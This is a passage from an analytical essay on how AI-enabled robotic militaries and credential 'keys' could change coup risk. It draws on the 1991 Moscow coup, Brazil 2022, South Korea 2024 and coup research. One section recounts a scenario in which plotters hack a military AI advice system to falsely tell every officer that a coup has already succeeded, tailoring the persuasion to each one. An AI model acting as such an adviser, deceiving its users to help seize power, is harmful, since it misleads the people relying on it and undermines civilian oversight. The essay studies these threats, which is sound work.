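Milley never claimed a legal power to stop a launch. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) that September that he was outside the chain of command but inside the "chain of communication", so that he could advise the president. The president could also bypass him, because a plan that Trump had signed sent messages between the president and the combatant commanders through the chairman "unless otherwise directed".

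In his memorandum, Milley also makes the stronger claim that nuclear procedures require a "decision conference" to authenticate and verify the president's order. The participants, who include the defence secretary, the chairman and a lawyer, discuss whether the order is legal and proportionate. This is hard to reconcile with a president who needs nobody's agreement. Perhaps the conference must happen but nobody in it has a vote. Outsiders cannot tell whether a president could skip it, because the detailed procedures are classified.

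In practice, a watch officer who took a call from Trump would have remembered the meeting and might have insisted on finding Milley first. That could have allowed some time for argument, at least if no enemy missiles were in the air. If Trump had known the rules and told the officer to go ahead without Milley, the meeting might not have delayed the order at all.

Critics and defenders disagree about whether Milley was reminding his staff of the rules or expanding his own role. He testified that he had not tried to change the process or insert himself in the chain of command. *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?* (Greenberg and Jacobson, 2021) found that Pentagon guidelines include the chairman in the discussion before a decision. Milley's words to the staff were therefore defensible, but a junior officer could easily have taken them to mean that no order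 was valid without him. During a real attack, that misunderstanding could have delayed a lawful response if Milley could not be reached.

### Moscow, August 1991

In August 1991 Soviet officials went much further and cut a head of state off from his nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros in Crimea when senior officials tried to remove him from power. Officers of the General Staff kept his nuclear briefcase, code-named Cheget, in a guesthouse about a hundred metres away. The World (2016) describes the briefcase, popularly called the "nuclear button", as a portable device that connected him to the command centre of the missile forces. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseev, also had briefcases.

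Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates the prosecutors' account. At 16:32 on 18 August, every line to the guesthouse went dead except a radio telephone to a nearby exchange. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the duty officer that this was how it should be and that it would last 24 hours. In Moscow, the officer responsible for the president's link heard that a rock slide had broken the cable. The next day the General Staff ordered the briefcase crew home. The crew wiped the terminal's memory and flew back in Gorbachev's plane.

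Neither Yazov nor Moiseev could legally take Gorbachev's place. Soviet rules provided a spare briefcase for the vice president if the president died or left office. The vice president, Gennady Yanaev, was the plotters' figurehead. Only the military could activate the briefcase, and Tsypkin finds no evidence that it did. So officers with no right to choose the country's leader could decide whether to treat Yanaev as leader for nuclear purposes.

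The plotters took away Gorbachev's control without using the codes, because the KGB, the Soviet security service, ran his telephones and disconnected them. But the plotters do not seem to have gained control of the weapons. Tsypkin cites well-informed sources who say the heads of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force agreed to block any orders from the conspirators. He also reports that operators in Moscow switched off the other two briefcases once Gorbachev's had vanished. If this is right, subordinates locked out their own minister and chief of staff, much as an administrator might cancel a user's password.

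Nobody has established whether anyone could have launched a missile during those days. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff division responsible for the nuclear briefcases, testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. Yuri Maslyukov, the head of the Soviet defence industry commission, said the General Staff could still launch a retaliatory strike without the president. These accounts could both be true if Boldyrev meant the normal launch procedure and Maslyukov meant an emergency one.

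Moiseev's loyalty is also unclear. Tsypkin counts him among the coup's supporters, but the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) carries a correction that this had not been established. Time's *Where Was the Black Box?*, written just after the coup, reported that the plotters held the release codes for 76 hours. According to the prosecutors, however, the crew kept the briefcase until they handed it over to the General Staff with its memory erased.

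Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about the weapons on 2 September and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021). The Moscow Times quotes Valentin Stepankov, one of the prosecutors, as concluding that the top generals of the army and the KGB had controlled the nuclear forces and that the briefcase was nonessential.

Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, told the Los Angeles Times that in the early 1980s the Soviet Union had built a system that let its top leaders fire many of the newest missiles by remote command, bypassing everyone below them in the chain of command. The design kept the weapons under political control as long as the right politicians were at the top. It bears directly on AI-enabled forces because plotters at the top with working codes could have launched the missiles without needing crews who might refuse.

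### How an informal veto works

As far as anyone knows, nobody gave an order to launch in these crises, so nobody disobeyed one. Schlesinger and Milley relied on being told about an order before anyone carried it out, when they could still have asked for confirmation, called a lawyer or argued with the president. Such a veto works by delay and by what junior officers expect to happen, and it needs no basis in law.

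Officers' check on nuclear use is weakest against a president who insists on a strike. Wellerstein reads a November 2017 congressional hearing as showing that the armed forces had no formal procedure for that case. He suspects that officers used to civilian control would be very reluctant to block a president except in the most extreme situation, and adds that a military veto over nuclear use would arguably violate civilian control.

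Someone with an informal veto also has good reason to keep quiet about it. Ford was furious when he learned what Schlesinger had told reporters, because he thought it undermined presidential authority. The Pentagon's historians say that Ford would have dismissed Schlesinger promptly if he hadn't wanted to project calm after Nixon's resignation. An officer who held such a veto today would probably deny it, so a denial might not be good evidence that the veto doesn't exist.

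Automation would remove most opportunities for this kind of delay. A watch officer may wait for the chairman to join the call because he remembers a meeting, but software that checks a president's digital signature will wait only if engineers have programmed it to. Adding that requirement would turn the chairman's informal influence into a formal power, and somebody would have to decide openly whether he should have it. Pakistan has given its service chiefs seats in its nuclear command, but American law has never given officers a comparable right.

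### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear weapons are nearly useless for taking over a country. Plotters can't use a missile to guard a television station, and few people would believe a threat by plotters to destroy their own capital. The Soviet plotters needed bodyguards, telephone engineers and tanks. So it is only mildly reassuring that no officer is known to have used nuclear codes to seize power. Ground robots and armed drones, by contrast, could surround a parliament and patrol the streets.

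Nuclear weapons also stay locked almost all the time, while an army of robots in daily use would have to be unlocked again and again. Suppose an army has 10,000 robots, each needs a fresh credential every morning, and the check wrongly fails one time in 10,000. On average, one robot a day would fail to start, and in a war some of those robots would be facing an enemy. Commanders would soon ask for credentials that last a month, or for permission to let their deputies issue them. The "never" requirement usually takes priority for nuclear weapons in peacetime because hardly anyone needs to use them, but for robots in daily use the pressure would mostly be to meet the "always" requirement.

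A writer for War on the Rocks observes that American nuclear safeguards are designed mainly for the period before the president releases a weapon. He argues that no command system can combine the flexibility war requires with the tight control that prevents unauthorised launches. A working robot army would spend much of its time already released, outside the period those safeguards are mainly designed for.

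Plotters could isolate a president who commands robots as easily as the KGB isolated Gorbachev, and the isolation could matter more. Wellerstein suggests that a system requiring several leaders to approve a nuclear strike could fall back to a single decision-maker in set circumstances, so that an enemy would gain nothing by killing one of them. If a similar rule passed control of a robot brigade to a general whenever the president stopped answering, plotters could exploit it by cutting his telephone and blaming a rock slide.

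Codes also give less protection when the wrong people have both the weapon and plenty of time. A thief with a stolen warhead expects soldiers to come looking within hours, so a lock that would take weeks to defeat may be good enough. Officers who control a depot can work undisturbed for months, with the manuals and their own technicians. Detonating a nuclear weapon properly is difficult, which gives its designers a chance to make the lock part of the process. A robot is easier to convert because, if its computer rejects the officers' orders, they may be able to replace the computer and keep the wheels, the cameras and the gun.

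## Would holding the keys make a commander's refusal harder to overcome?

Schlesinger and Milley could at most have slowed a president down. A general whose credential the software requires is in a stronger position to refuse, at least on paper, because the robots stay in their depot until she acts. How long her refusal holds depends on how quickly the ruler can replace her with someone who will comply. Its value also depends on whether generals were the ones who stopped illegal orders before such software existed, and in South Korea in 2024 it was mostly other people who did.

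### Why a key might strengthen a refusal

When a general in an ordinary army refuses an order, she removes only herself. The president can phone her deputy, then a brigade commander, then a colonel, until he finds officers willing to carry it out. But if he needs a credential that only she holds to command the force, finding willing officers does not get him past her refusal.

Soldiers who dislike an order also find it hard to refuse together. Each has to guess what the others will do, because a captain who refuses alone may go to prison without having stopped anything. Suppose each of a hundred officers would refuse if he expected thirty others to refuse. If none of them expects that, they will all obey an order they dislike. A lone key-holder doesn't have to guess, and three key-holders could decide together in one phone call.

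The general could also refuse earlier than the officers of conventional troops, who may not work out what an operation is for until their soldiers are at the doors of the legislature. If the brigade needs a new credential for each operation, she can withhold it and stop the brigade from leaving the depot.

### Why it might weaken one

The president can usually dismiss a general who refuses an order, and the credential for controlling the robots probably passes to the general's successor. He can also dismiss a general who commands human soldiers, but the successor inherits the same soldiers, and if they were reluctant before, they probably still will be. A successor in charge of robots only has to use the credential, so one compliant officer may be enough.

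The general would also lose her best excuse. In an ordinary army, she can tell the president that the troops won't carry out his order, which isn't open defiance and is hard for him to check. Once machines do the work, she can only tell him that she herself won't do it, and the control software will probably have recorded the minute his request arrived.

Soldiers can also resist an order by carrying it out badly. They can drive slowly, pretend to misunderstand an instruction or leave a side door unguarded, and nobody can prove afterwards that they did so on purpose. An army of robots would not resist in this way.

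### Brazil, 2022

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in October 2022. General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, then commander of the army, and Lieutenant-Brigadier Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, then commander of the air force, later told the Federal Police that Bolsonaro had summoned them to discuss how he might stay in power. JURIST's *Former Brazil military officials say former president Bolsonaro called meetings* (2024) describes their testimony, which the Supreme Court made public in March 2024.

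At one meeting the defence minister, General Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, put a draft decree on the table. The news site Preto no Branco quotes a police transcript in which Baptista says he understood that the decree would keep the new government out of office. He refused to accept the document and left the room. By his account, Freire Gomes would not examine it either, while Admiral Almir Garnier, the navy commander, did not object. According to Brazil Reports, Freire Gomes told the police that Garnier "made himself available to the president" and offered him sailors.

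The witnesses disagree about how far the refusal went. According to Congresso em Foco, Baptista said Freire Gomes had warned Bolsonaro that he might arrest him. An Associated Press story in the Daily Journal attributes the warning to both commanders, but Brasil de Fato notes that their testimonies conflict on whether anyone threatened an arrest. Both men also had good reason to describe themselves as firm, since they were testifying about a plot that had implicated a fellow service chief.

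If Freire Gomes did make the threat, the power to stop a robot brigade from acting would not have let him carry it out. He would have needed soldiers or police willing to detain a president.

Freire Gomes also relied on the kind of excuse that automation would take away. DW's *Brazil military leaders told police Bolsonaro mulled a coup* quotes him as having told Bolsonaro that, under the conditions at the time, reversing the result was impossible "from a military standpoint", which is partly a claim about what the army could do. Baptista said a coup attempt would possibly have taken place if Freire Gomes had agreed. He also recalled that Bolsonaro got "scared" when he saw how little military support he had, according to The Brazilian Report.

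It isn't clear why Bolsonaro did not replace Freire Gomes. One plausible reason is that a new commander would have faced the same officers and soldiers, with only about two months between the election and Lula's inauguration. If the army had consisted mostly of robots, a new commander could have used its full strength from his first day.

If each service chief had held the credential for his own service's robots, the army's and the air force's machines would have stayed idle, much as their soldiers did. But Garnier's offer would have mattered much more. He could have sent the navy's machines to the capital himself, instead of having to get sailors there and persuade them to point rifles at their fellow citizens. A small force might have been enough if the other services' machines stayed idle.

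If the software had required all three chiefs to approve, Bolsonaro would have had to replace two of them. If only the defence minister had held a key, the man who brought the decree would have held it. Brazil's outcome would therefore have depended mainly on who held the keys. Giving each service a separate key, the most obvious arrangement, might have made a coup attempt more likely.

The courts have since sided with the commanders who refused. On 11 September 2025 a Supreme Court panel voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro of an attempted coup and four other offences, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months (El Destape's *Por qué Jair Bolsonaro está preso* lists the charges). The dissenting judge, Luiz Fux, wanted to annul the case. The panel also convicted Nogueira and Garnier. Garnier got 24 years and is the only service chief convicted in the case (Rojas, 2026, *Brazil Navy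 Ex-Chief Gets 24 Years for Coup Plot*).

Bolsonaro has been under house arrest since March 2026. His lawyers asked the court in May to annul the conviction, but even his political allies think that unlikely, according to Estado de Minas' *Condenação de Bolsonaro completa um ano com STF em crise* (2026). His sentence may still be reduced under a law that softens punishments for coup plotters. Congress overrode Lula's veto of the law, and the Supreme Court is voting on it between 4 and 15 December, according to the Rio Times' *Brazil Court Tests Law Cutting Coup Terms* (2026). Two justices voted in favour on the first day (Petrov, *Two Brazil Justices Back Coup Sentence Cuts*, 2026).

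### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly and the election commission. CBS News reported that the decree lasted about six hours, until enough lawmakers broke through a military blockade to vote it down unanimously.

Yoon's top commanders did not stop him. On 21 September 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted five of them of playing key roles in an insurrection. Choi's (2026) article for the news site iNews24, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*, describes the judgment in detail.

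| Commander | Main finding | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung, Defence Counterintelligence Command | Planned the arrest of 14 prominent people and the seizure of election servers | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo, Capital Defence Command | Sent troops to the assembly and passed on an order to drag lawmakers out | 15 years |
| Moon Sang-ho, Defence Intelligence Command | Planned to detain election officials and sent troops to the commission | 12 years |
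| Park An-su, army chief of staff and martial law commander | Issued the decree banning political activity and asked the police to block the assembly | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun, Army Special Warfare Command | Sent special forces to the assembly and took the leading part in trying to stop the vote | 9 years |

Most of the delay came from lower in the chain of command. Yoon told Lee to have soldiers enter the chamber and carry the members out, and Lee passed this on. CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law* reports that, according to the prosecutors' indictment, Yoon also said the troops could shoot if they had to. Yet the soldiers didn't drag lawmakers from the chamber. The court attributed the lack of direct force at the assembly to resistance from citizens and to field commanders and soldiers doing their jobs passively. It gave the same explanation for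 why nobody carried out Yeo's orders, as Segye Ilbo's *'계엄 가담' 軍지휘관들 중형* reports, and refused to count the orders' failure in his favour.

Some subordinates took an active part. Kim Hyun-tae commanded the 707th Special Missions Group, whose troops broke the assembly's windows and cut its power. In August a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison and two brigadier generals to ten and five years (The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026)). Their superiors also showed some restraint. Lee told his troops to go unarmed, and Park forbade the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds, for which the court gave both men some credit.

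In an AI-enabled force, commanders could still have shown restraint, because a general can disable a robot's weapon as easily as she can forbid a soldier to carry one. But there would have been no soldiers on the ground to hold back. Robots ordered to clear the chamber would have tried to do so, and lawmakers might never have got through a robot cordon.

A key might not have helped. Yoon would have needed credentials from the unit commanders, from Park or from the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, who had planned the operation with him. The heads of the four units that Yoon used all did what he wanted, and the court found that each of them knew it was unlawful.

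Park, the army's chief of staff, is the most interesting candidate. The court found that he either didn't know troops were heading for the assembly or heard about it only afterwards, and it saw too little evidence that he had joined in the planning. Yoon and Kim had bypassed him. If the brigades had been robots that needed Park's credential, Yoon and Kim would have had to ask him first, giving an officer outside the plot a chance to refuse. He signed the decree and called the police that night, which suggests he would probably have given in. A key would have given South Korea one more chance to stop the operation, but the robots would have replaced the people who actually obstructed it.

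In a related case, an appeals court on 4 December 2026 reduced Yoon's sentence to 23 years for sending drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 in the hope that North Korea would respond and give him a pretext for martial law. It gave Kim 23 years and Yeo ten, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the court also revised the sentence of Kim Yong-dae, who had led the Drone Operations Command. The drones were not autonomous weapons, and people still had to prepare and launch them, but the officer in charge of the country's military drones did not keep them out of the plot.

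The main verdicts aren't final. *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon* (Connor, 2026) reports that Yoon was sentenced to life for insurrection on 19 February 2026. He has appealed, and prosecutors are asking for the death penalty. *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* (UA.News), citing the Korea Herald, gives 26 January 2027 as the date of the ruling. The five commanders' sentences also come from a trial court.

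### The law on refusing orders

An officer who withholds a credential from her president is disobeying an order, so she needs to know whether the law supports her. American military law requires her to obey lawful orders and to disobey "manifestly" unlawful ones. Many orders are neither clearly lawful nor manifestly unlawful, and courts presume that these are lawful. If she refuses one, she risks prosecution and won't know whether a court agrees with her until long afterwards.

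The presumption is particularly awkward for an officer who suspects a coup. Nohle points out in *Reforming Military Obedience* that when American soldiers decide whether an order is lawful, the law lets them consider mainly those limits on government power that protect human dignity. An order to shoot prisoners plainly violates such a limit. But soldiers generally cannot refuse an order on the grounds that the president lacked the legal authority to start the operation. An order to put robots around a legislature "for its protection" may harm nobody, and the only thing wrong with it may be that the president has no right to give it.

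Nohle wants to give soldiers a right to refuse when they honestly and reasonably believe an order exceeds the legal powers of the person giving it. She cites research showing that ordinary people tend to obey too readily even when no law obliges them to, which should ease fears that such a right would lead to chaos or mutiny. But the same finding weakens the case for relying on generals as gatekeepers, because a general who shares this tendency will hand over control of the robots when ordered to.

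In *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, Dan Maurer, a law professor and retired army lawyer, considers a senior commander who is told to use force at home when the order looks lawful but seems to threaten the public's rights. He imagines an unpopular president facing mostly peaceful protests weeks before an election. The president orders the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to rewrite the rules on force so that troops may kill to protect property, even when nobody is in immediate danger. The president then tells the general in charge of Northern Command, which supports homeland security, to send military police, intelligence units and aircraft to help the police against the protesters.

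The legal advice in Maurer's scenario is realistic. The Justice Department has circulated a draft opinion that the plan is lawful. Lawyers at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff have doubts but refuse to put them in writing, so the only written advice the two officers have supports the president. Bolsonaro's commanders had a similar experience, if investigators are right that his justice minister served as a kind of "legal translator" of the plan for them (A Gazeta do Acre, 2024).

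Maurer argues that senior officers swear to defend a constitution that commits them to both civilian control of the armed forces and civil rights. Neither its text nor the usual theories of civil-military relations, he argues, settles which comes first. He quotes an 1827 Supreme Court ruling that the law gives subordinate officers no right to review the president's judgment. He proposes a "safe harbour" statute that would protect senior officers who defy a president in narrow circumstances and guide them on when to do so. He hopes it would both restrain presidents and make confrontations rarer.

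The political scientist Samuel Finer warned in 1962 that professional soldiers may come to see themselves as custodians of the nation who must rescue it from its politicians. A statute that tells generals when they may defy a president could strengthen that belief, a danger Maurer discusses. The statute might also do less than Maurer hopes if the officers hold keys to robots. Protection from prosecution would make a general braver, but the president could still replace her unless the statute also stopped him from dismissing her.

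South Korean judges have taken a stricter view of senior officers than of junior ones. In the February trial, guilt depended on whether each defendant had recognised the plan's aim of subverting the constitution, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *내란 공범 여부 가른 ‘국헌문란 인식·공유’*. The head of the assembly's police guard got three years, less than the statutory minimum of five, partly because, as a mid-ranking officer, he might have struggled to judge the order on the spot. The court acquitted two other men who may not have understood what they were helping with.

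The judges made no such allowance for Park in September. He claimed that he had acted under coercion, and they considered that Kim might have reminded him that insubordination was a crime. But they said an army chief knew there was no emergency resembling war and could have told the president so (Segye Ilbo's *여인형 징역 18년·이진우 15년*). A court would probably hold a general with the key to a robot brigade to the same standard. But it could do so only if the coup failed, and handing over the key might make the coup succeed.

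### How quickly can a ruler find someone who will say yes?

If a ruler can dismiss key-holders who refuse, the post may be a weak obstacle even when most candidates would refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that the ruler needs one key-holder's consent and each candidate independently has a 20% chance of complying. If the ruler replaces each one who refuses, the chance that at least one of *n* candidates complies is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 89% for ten candidates.

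Requiring approval from three offices makes refusal much harder to overcome at first, because the chance that all three original holders comply is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But the ruler can keep anyone who agrees and replace only those who refuse. If the ruler tries up to ten candidates for each office, the chance of filling all three with people who comply is 0.89³, or about 71%.

The time it takes to replace a key-holder may matter more than the number of keys. In a six-hour crisis like the one in Seoul, if the law or the technology delays a new key-holder's takeover by a day, the ruler can ask only the current one, and with a single key his chance of success is 20%. If he can replace a holder every hour, he can try six candidates for each office, and his chance is 40% even with three keys. With hourly replacement, it would take six separate offices to bring his chance below 20%.

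Delay helps less when the crisis is long. Bolsonaro had about two months, and in these calculations a ruler who could try one candidate a day for each of three offices would almost certainly succeed within a month. The general's refusal only delays the ruler, so somebody else, such as a legislature or a court, has to act in the meantime.

All these figures assume that candidates decide independently, which real officers wouldn't. Suppose there is an even chance that the order is so plainly illegal that nobody will obey it, and an even chance that it is unclear enough for each candidate to comply with a probability of 0.4. The average probability of compliance is still 0.2. After ten candidates, though, the ruler's chance with one key is only about 50%, because in half of all cases no candidate will ever comply. Three keys lower it only to 49%. They also provide less protection on the first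 attempt, when his chance is 3.2% rather than the 0.8% it would be if officers decided independently, since an order that one officer finds acceptable will probably seem acceptable to the others.

A ruler will also choose candidates he expects to comply. If he knows his generals well enough to pick people who each have a 60% chance of complying, three new key-holders will all agree at the first request 22% of the time.

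A ruler may also start looking for willing officers long before he gives the order. The Seoul court found that Yoon and his defence minister had met Yeo, Lee and Kwak several times before the declaration, and that Yoon and Kwak had talked over dinner. A ruler who spends a year sounding out officers in private can consider dozens of them without publicly dismissing anyone. A rule that slows replacement won't delay him if he has already put willing officers in the posts.

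## Would the same control make a military takeover more likely?

The commanders in Brazil and South Korea had to decide whether to help somebody else seize power. A general who can start a robot brigade with her own credential could seize power for herself, without persuading any soldiers to follow her. Automation would therefore make some coups easier. Officers might not attempt more of them, though, because having the means to take power doesn't give anyone a reason to do it.

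### How soldiers choose sides

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats coups as coordination games, which he defines as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects two common views of a coup, as a battle that the stronger side wins and as an election among officers that the more popular side wins.

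A colonel who hears that a general has taken the presidential palace has to choose a side. If he resists and most of the army has joined the coup, his soldiers may die for nothing. If he joins and the coup fails, he may go to prison. He therefore backs the side he expects to win, even if he would rather it lost. To judge which side that is, he has to predict what the other colonels will do, while they try to predict what he will do.

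The plotters' main task is to make everyone believe that they have already won. Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, reports that Singh calls this "making a fact". This is why plotters rush to the radio station. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh says plotters must first create doubt about whether the government is in charge and then make it clear that they are in charge themselves. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, adds that, according to Singh, they shouldn't waste airtime on the justice of their cause but should announce that the important commanders have joined them, since the announcement may make this true.

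Singh compiled data on 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016) quotes him as saying he also spent 300 hours talking with participants in ten attempts in Ghana. Most of the officers told him their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose.

Coups succeeded far more often when senior officers led them. Hale (2018), in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*, gives Singh's success rates as almost 70% for coups led by generals, just over 40% for those led by majors and colonels, and under 30% for those led by captains and lower ranks. Singh argues that other officers are more likely to believe a general who claims to have won, and that a general has the connections to spread the claim.

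In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) found an even wider gap when they sorted 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 by the leaders' political position instead of their rank. "Elite officers", such as defence ministers, service chiefs and members of ruling juntas, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts. All other officers succeeded in 29%. Under this definition, Colonel Nasser was not an elite officer when he led Egypt's coup of 1952, but he was one two years later, when he sat on the junta and pushed General Naguib aside. Nearly all the gatekeepers of an AI-enabled force would count as elite officers.

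These rates don't prove that rank works through persuasion. Sutton points out that senior officers may command more force. They may also succeed more often because they wait for a good moment and make fewer hopeless attempts. A general with a robot brigade would have both the authority of her rank and the force, so she would benefit whether persuasion or force explains the rates.

### What the keys would remove, and what would remain

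Coup plotters usually have to recruit people first, which is dangerous. The middle-ranking officers behind Turkey's May 1960 coup brought in four generals at a late stage, and the chief of the general staff still opposed them. Hale argues that forces as large and scattered as Turkey's are hard to turn against a government without the top commanders. A general whose credential covers ten automated brigades in ten cities could order them all out from one place without recruiting other commanders.

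She would also have much less reason to fear that her own forces would desert. According to Singh, the plotters of the August 1991 Moscow coup had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that officers and soldiers were abandoning the plot in large numbers. Orbach writes that the plotters became almost certain their troops would disobey, and called off the attack on the parliament building at the last moment. If their forces had been robots, they would not have had this reason to call it off.

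Middle-ranking officers have also ended coups by arresting the leaders. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz notes that this happened in Ghana in 1967, even though the plotters controlled the messages reaching the army. She thinks Singh understates how much the officers' loyalty to the government mattered there. An automated army would have fewer such officers, and those who remained might not command anyone who could make an arrest.

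Automation might even make Singh's theory less accurate. He found that coups are rarely bloody because officers don't want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or fire on their own army. Sutton observes that the theory depends on this reluctance, since officers who cared more about their beliefs than about bloodshed would fight for the side they preferred. Key-holders on both sides might be readier to fight if they would lose robots rather than soldiers. Coups could then become more like battles, in which the number of working machines matters more than the broadcast. This is a guess, since nobody has yet fought a coup with robots.

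Other armed forces would remain a serious obstacle. Defence-in-Depth's *How do Military Coups Fail?* (2016) says that plotters must arrest or otherwise neutralise the country's leaders and move so fast that other units see no choice but to acquiesce or resist in vain. One general's robots might face another service's robots, the police, or a guard force that the ruler keeps separate to stop coups.

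Negative control is useful to coup plotters. A coup usually needs a small force that acts and a much larger one that does nothing, and plotters have had to persuade the larger force to stay out. A general with negative control can instead immobilize the brigades that would have defended the president by withholding her credential. A rule that stops her from starting the robots alone therefore doesn't prevent her from helping a coup.

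Plotters would still need some legitimacy, although scholars disagree about how much. Marginal Revolution quotes Singh as finding no sign that public opposition deters officers from attempting coups. Orbach thinks Singh goes too far, and notes that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into the centre of Tokyo, and some senior generals seemed ready to support them. The attempt collapsed once the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered the generals to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

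Legitimacy affected different people in these two cases. The emperor's order influenced the generals as well as the soldiers, and a general with robots might obey a similar order today. The Turkish crowds were effective partly because they confronted soldiers in person, but a crowd that surrounds a robot tank can influence the people who control it only if they are watching and care.

Finally, the plotters would have to govern. DW's *Coup failure* argues that the Turkish plotters would have struggled to control the state even if they had won, because groups that had sympathised with earlier coups, including the business elite, opposed this one. Forethought expects that AI workers could eventually replace officials who went on strike, but a state could automate its army long before its tax offices and hospitals. A general who seized the capital with an automated army might therefore still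 need thousands of civil servants to keep working.

### Six commanders or two key-holders

A coup could be much easier to organize if fewer people had to agree to it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a coup needs all six brigade commanders around a capital, and each joins with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others. The chance that all six join is 1.6%. If robots replace the soldiers and only two key-holders have to agree, each with the same independent probability, the chance rises to 25%, sixteen times as high.

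This exaggerates the difference, because officers watch one another. Suppose the officers are angry half the time, when each joins with a probability of 0.9, and content the other half, when each joins with a probability of 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but all six join about 27% of the time and both key-holders join 41% of the time. Needing only the two key-holders therefore makes the plotters only about 1.5 times as likely to get the officers they need. In the extreme case, where every officer joins if he expects the rest to join, a convincing broadcast can bring in six officers as easily as two.

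Secrecy gives plotters another reason to prefer a small group. If each officer they approach has a 10% chance of reporting them, they have an 81% chance of going unreported if they need two officers, but only 53% if they need six. A general who can command the force with a single credential avoids this risk, because no other officers have to be approached.

Automation would also make coups harder for junior officers. Officers outside the political elite led 286 of the 477 attempts that Albrecht and colleagues counted. Many of them relied on troops they commanded in person, and a colonel with neither troops nor a credential would have little to rebel with. In the extreme case where automation ended all 286 attempts and changed nothing else, successful coups in the data would fall from 229 to 146. Elite officers would have to make over 50% more attempts, at the same success rate, to bring the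 total back to 229. The total number of coups could therefore fall even if key-holders found it easier to take power.

The coups that remained might do more lasting harm, at least in authoritarian states. Albrecht and colleagues found that coups by outsiders roughly doubled the likelihood that an authoritarian regime would become a democracy within about two years. Coups by elite officers had no significant effect on that likelihood, but they made a change to another authoritarian regime more than ten times as likely. Outsiders tended to break up the group that ran the country, though they were not necessarily democrats, whereas elite officers usually wanted to keep that group in place with themselves at the top.

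### A false announcement from a trusted adviser

Even before anyone has built a robot army, officers could use AI to carry out a coup by convincing soldiers that everyone else will go along with it. In a scenario from Forethought, a military still relies mostly on human soldiers but depends on AI for strategic advice. Several companies sell such systems, but most personnel use the best one. As tension with a foreign power grows, some senior officers decide that the civilian government is about to ruin the country's security. A few of them have clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools. They break into the advice system and use it to tell everyone in the military, at the same moment, that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters then occupy the main government buildings, and the rest of the armed forces put up no serious opposition.

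This works like the radio broadcast but is more dangerous. An officer who hears a general on the radio knows that the general wants to be believed, but he may regard his own AI adviser as neutral. The system could also use the argument most likely to persuade each officer, for example by naming colleagues who have supposedly joined the takeover.

The plan has weaknesses. Officers can telephone one another, and a few calls to colleagues who have supposedly joined might expose the lie. The president could also appear on television or social media, as Erdoğan did. The scenario depends on officers trusting a single system too much to check it, and on the plotters winning before anyone checks.

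The American military is not close to that degree of dependence, but some units already do much more with fewer people. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI and software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Its main finding was that the corps could target artillery as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history with two thousand fewer service members, according to *MWI Podcast* (2024) from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the study.

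The software has spread since then. DefenseScoop reports that an intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division has built its own AI tools in the Maven Smart System, and that the unit's leaders say the tools reduce staff work. According to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), the Pentagon has decided to make the system a formal programme of record, which generally means a regular place in its budget. (CJADC2 is its plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services.)

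The Telegraph India quotes Helen Toner, who runs CSET, as saying that "human operators are still the ones making crucial decisions". The finding about the 18th Airborne Corps also concerns the people who choose and process targets. An artillery unit still needs gun crews, who could refuse to shell their own capital. But a general with a small targeting staff has fewer people who might notice and question a strange list of targets. If one system like Maven became the standard source of advice across the services, it would also give plotters the kind of shared channel that Forethought describes.

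### Would officers have more reason to rebel?

The argument so far has been about whether officers could turn on a ruler. Economists and political scientists have modelled when they would want to, starting from the guardianship dilemma. None of the three models below includes robots, so their implications for automated forces are inferences.

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) describes a game between a ruler and a general. The ruler chooses the general and decides how many resources to give her. She then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. After that, an outside threat, such as a foreign army or a rebellion, attacks whoever is in power, and the general must defeat it with the same resources.

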